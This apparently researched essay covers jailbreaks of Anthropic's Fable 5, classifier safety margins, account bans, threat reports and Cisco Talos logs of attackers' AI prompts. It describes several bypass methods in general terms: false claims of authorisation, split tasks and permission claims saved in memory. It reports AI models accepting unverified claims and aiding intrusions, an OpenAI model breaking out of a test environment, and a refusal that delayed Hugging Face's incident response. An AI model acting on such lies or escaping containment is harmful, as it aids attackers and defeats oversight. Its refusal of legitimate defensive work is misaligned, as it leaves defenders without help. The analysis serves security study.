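The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic's announcement gives no figure. Within days of the relaunch, users complained that Fable 5 had become more restrictive about code and wouldn't answer basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article about the dispute. The new classifier targets cybersecurity, so the biology complaints may concern safeguards the model had from the start.

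### The dispute over how serious the bypass was

Anthropic accepted that Amazon's technique worked but argued that it had let nothing dangerous past the safeguards. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic tested them. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, could produce the same demonstration as Fable 5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had only unlocked routine defensive work, which its classifiers blocked as a precaution.

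Anthropic had also objected when the order arrived that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

Others were less forgiving. The security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out that Anthropic had presented Fable 5 as the safe version of a dangerous model. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), he wrote that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* accepted that the model's abilities justified a cautious release, but cited the episode as an example of why guardrails on a public model can't be relied on. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which discloses a tie to Amazon's board, said the researchers had obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack.

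Schneier and Anthropic can both be right, because Schneier was writing about whether the front line held and Anthropic about what got past it. Anthropic's comparison is useful evidence because anyone with Amazon's report and access to the other models could repeat it. But it covers only the flaws Amazon found, and a weaker model's success on those doesn't show how much more someone would have extracted from Fable 5 by continuing to use the same technique. Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason to play down the bypass.

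After Anthropic's repair, an attacker who tries Amazon's technique gets an answer from Opus 4.8. If Anthropic is right that Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities, the attacker may receive much the same help as before unless Opus 4.8 refuses.

Accounts of the episode sometimes confuse it with another jailbreak claim from the same month. Someone well known for jailbreaking AI models claimed to have got round Fable 5's restrictions with cooperating AI agents. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic didn't count this as a true jailbreak because it hadn't bypassed the separate classifiers. Anthropic also said that some of the published answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. On that account, the agents got past the model's own refusals but not the classifiers, whereas Amazon's technique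 got past both.

The security firm 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already knew about, and 11 of them worked on Fable 5 on its first day. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, compares this with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The fall is large, but the withdrawal cut 0DIN's testing short, so Hall treats 11 as a minimum. The count also doesn't measure how much harm each jailbreak could do.

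### The safety margin and the severity scale

Anthropic's argument that the bypass was minor depends on which requests its classifiers were set to block. They block clearly harmful cybersecurity requests, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which could come from either an attacker or a defender. They also block a band of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

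A jailbreak that makes requests look only slightly safer than they are can get only those inside the margin past the classifier, and answering these is unlikely to do harm. The German outpost zone in Flanders worked on a similar principle, since attackers could take ground there without reaching anything the defenders had to keep. A universal jailbreak would cross the whole margin at once, but Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 when it relaunched the model.

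Ordinary users work inside this outpost zone, and some of them are defenders. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud-based model to help investigate, but it refused. The company had to switch to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, which delayed its response. Most organisations couldn't have made that switch during an emergency.

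There was no agreed way to decide whether a bypass like Amazon's was an emergency. Anthropic has therefore proposed scoring each jailbreak on four measures, in a draft it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do as much | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
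| Breadth | It works for a narrow set of tasks | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

Amazon's technique would score low on capability gain if Anthropic's comparison is right. Its discoverability could have risen overnight if someone had posted the method, so a developer would need to keep revising the scores.

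None of the four measures covers how the backup layers would respond to a jailbreak. Two jailbreaks could have the same score even if one produced a trail of suspicious requests that monitoring would notice within an hour and the other left no trail. A developer deciding how urgently to repair a classifier would want to know which kind of jailbreak had got past it.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reporting channels around the clock.

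Repairing safeguards depends on people reporting jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes Anthropic's new programme for Fable 5 as more open than usual, because anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity. Most other AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, so someone who finds one has less reason to tell the developer first.

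### What a ban costs an attacker

A developer can repair a classifier so that an attacker's technique stops working, and can also ban the attacker's account. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. In the January 2026 version of the page, it reported 1.45 million bans for the previous six months.

The almost eightfold rise in bans is hard to interpret. Anthropic bans accounts for any breach of its terms, including use from countries it doesn't serve, so the total includes more than jailbreakers. The number of bans could rise because abuse increased, detection improved, or one person used a script to open a very large number of accounts.

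Banned users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, a little over one for every ten appeals. The overturned bans were about 0.4% of all bans in the period. The share of mistaken bans could be higher, because some wrongly banned users will have opened another account or moved to another company instead of appealing.

These figures count accounts, not people, so they don't measure how quickly banned users return. One person who loses five accounts in a week adds as much to the total as five people who each lose one and give up. To measure returns, a company would have to recognise when a new account belongs to someone it has banned, which it would also have to do to enforce the ban.

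There is better evidence on how attackers avoid relying on their own accounts. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes how criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, stole several AI access keys from companies they had broken into. One attacker then used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that researchers at the network company Cisco found signs that some other attackers were working through compromised business accounts.

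Cancelling a stolen key stops the attack that depends on it, but the company that owned the key bears most of the loss. The attacker loses little and can look for another key. An attacker with a supply of stolen keys loses less from each ban, much as in the calculation with 20 accounts.

Attackers can also buy access from someone else. Google Cloud reports that the underground service Xanthorox, advertised as an independent AI model, runs partly on jailbroken commercial models. Customers of such a service may have no account with the developers of those models, so the developers can ban the seller but not the customers.

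A banned attacker may also stop using commercial services. Bianco writes that after developers banned them, state-sponsored groups moved their research to models they ran themselves. He mentions this only in passing and doesn't say how many groups moved or how soon. A ban still hinders an attacker whose alternative is a weaker model. Bianco thinks this effect is shrinking because models with public weights have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability.

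### Campaigns that monitoring caught

The companies' threat reports contain the best examples of a backup layer catching an attack that earlier layers had let through. In August 2025 Anthropic described frauds that used Claude, including a romance scam bot and a shop for stolen payment cards. Its November 2025 report described a much more ambitious operation by a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state.

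That group used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Its operators split the attacks into small technical tasks that looked innocent separately, and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions. Claude sometimes hindered the attackers by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

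Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and took about ten days to work out its full extent. It banned accounts as it identified them and warned the affected organisations. The campaign ran for longer than those ten days because it had started before Anthropic noticed it.

The input safeguards evidently let many individual requests through. Monitoring and human investigators stopped the operation after some of the break-ins had succeeded.

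By September 2026 Anthropic had found that every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to people working alone, operated in the same way. One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took mail from at least eight organisations and copied over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. The group also ran AI agents that checked whether security products could detect its malware and rebuilt any detected program until it passed the check. Laboratory researchers would call this group an adaptive attacker, although it was working against antivirus software and not Claude's own safeguards.

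In one of these attacks, a ShinyHunters affiliate went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. Another attack went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A monitor that took a day to recognise the pattern would have been too late to stop either one. The stolen key, by comparison, stayed in use for three weeks.

Anthropic stresses that none of the cyber operations in the report involved Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger cybersecurity safeguards than its other models. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 was on public sale for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers. Attackers may also have preferred models that were cheaper or that they already knew how to use.

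Threat reports can't show how often monitoring succeeds. Anthropic writes that it disrupted the activity in every case it describes, but its report couldn't include operations it never noticed. If it caught 50 serious campaigns in a year, the report would be the same whether attackers had run 55 or 500. A red-team test avoids this problem because the testers know how many attacks they sent.

The published cases aren't a random sample of the detected ones either. The September report consists of the most notable and novel cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and that it chose because it had enough detail to analyse. The study compared the accounts' behaviour with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and found attackers using AI in the later and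 more complex stages of their operations. An account that Anthropic closed after two suspicious requests would have left little to analyse, so the published cases may under-represent the safeguards' quick successes.

A company that reports on itself has reasons to emphasise the attacks it stopped. Outside evidence sometimes confirms part of its account. Microsoft, for example, published its own report on how the Russian group infected hotel guests' devices through the hotels' wifi. This supports Anthropic's description of the attack, but Microsoft could not check how long Anthropic took to notice it.

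### What attackers' own logs contain

In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published a study of attackers that didn't depend on an AI company. Tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep records of a user's prompts on the user's own computer, and Talos collected records that some attackers had accidentally exposed online. Unlike the AI companies' threat reports, these records include attackers the companies may not have caught.

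Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* concludes that guardrails "did not provide much protection". Attackers mostly claimed to own the system they were attacking, or described the work as a security competition or an authorised search for bugs, and the models often accepted these claims without verification. Others split up their tasks, or saved a general claim of permission in the tool's memory so that it applied to every later session. The researchers found no elaborate encoding or other sophisticated tricks.

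In one case, a man wanted to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The AI objected that many of these people had never signed up with him and described the plan as close to phishing. He replied that they were former users of his website. The AI accepted this claim without checking, invented an innocent explanation for the file names that contradicted the claim, and decided that "the ethical question evaporates".

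In another case, the model did resist, but too late. The attacker said he was stress-testing his home network and got a working tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected more and more firmly as it became clear that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions belonging to other people. By then he had the tool, although he struggled to fix its faults without the model's help.

Refusals didn't always stop the attack either. A Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model to look for weaknesses in an app on the messaging service Telegram. The model kept refusing, so he switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. His AI agent went on to copy a database with records of more than 1,300 users. Anyone who looked only at the first model's logs would conclude that its safeguards had worked.

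The most advanced operation, Hephaestus, divided its attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full plan. Its operators broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that any model had objected. Talos blames safeguards that check each request separately.

The logs also contain refusals that held. One model declined to run an exploit against a live website and asked for written authorisation. It also refused to build a fake personnel form after recognising that the form was meant to collect passwords. But in other conversations, the same user got help with attacks on login systems after claiming the site was his. Talos acknowledges that it often couldn't tell whether people like him had a client's permission, so some of the refusals may have been mistakes and some of the help legitimate.

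The attackers in the Talos logs have little in common with the automated ones in most laboratory tests. A short lie worked, so they did not need to try hundreds or thousands of prompts.

Karne's experiment, in which softer wording alone got many more answers from Gemma, comes closer to what real attackers did. The experiments on split tasks also resemble Hephaestus and the 2025 espionage campaign. Researchers usually count a refusal as the end of an attack, but a real attacker can take the same task to another model.

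A classifier trained to recognise jailbreaks may not help much against a short lie. The lie contains no odd wording or hidden code to detect, and checking it takes information from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity.

The logs come from people who were careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may behave differently. Someone who gave up after one refusal would leave little for Talos to find, which probably makes the safeguards look weaker than they were. Talos doesn't name the model in most of the cases it describes, so it's unclear how many of these attacks would get past the newest safeguards. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in how serious the threat appears.

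### The pause on new releases

By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had become more cautious about its classifiers. In an essay published on the 30th, its chief executive wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the reason, which was that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had already delayed some launches.

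The same essay announced a delay of at least six weeks in starting to train Anthropic's next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, distinguishes this delay from the release pause, though some news coverage treated them as one decision. Only the release pause depends on the misuse classifiers. The training delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, so that it behaves as its developers intend.

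Anthropic had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Its chief executive described the delays as costly, although the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger of misuse depends on what safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. Anthropic already had trained refusals, monitoring and bans behind its classifiers. If it had expected these backups to make up for weak classifiers, it could have released the new models while it improved the classifiers. Its decision to wait suggests that it didn't trust the backups that far, at least for models more capable than the ones it was already selling.

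Anthropic will also judge for itself when the classifiers are good enough to end the pause. The pause does not affect models already on the market, including those used by the attackers in the threat reports and the Talos logs.
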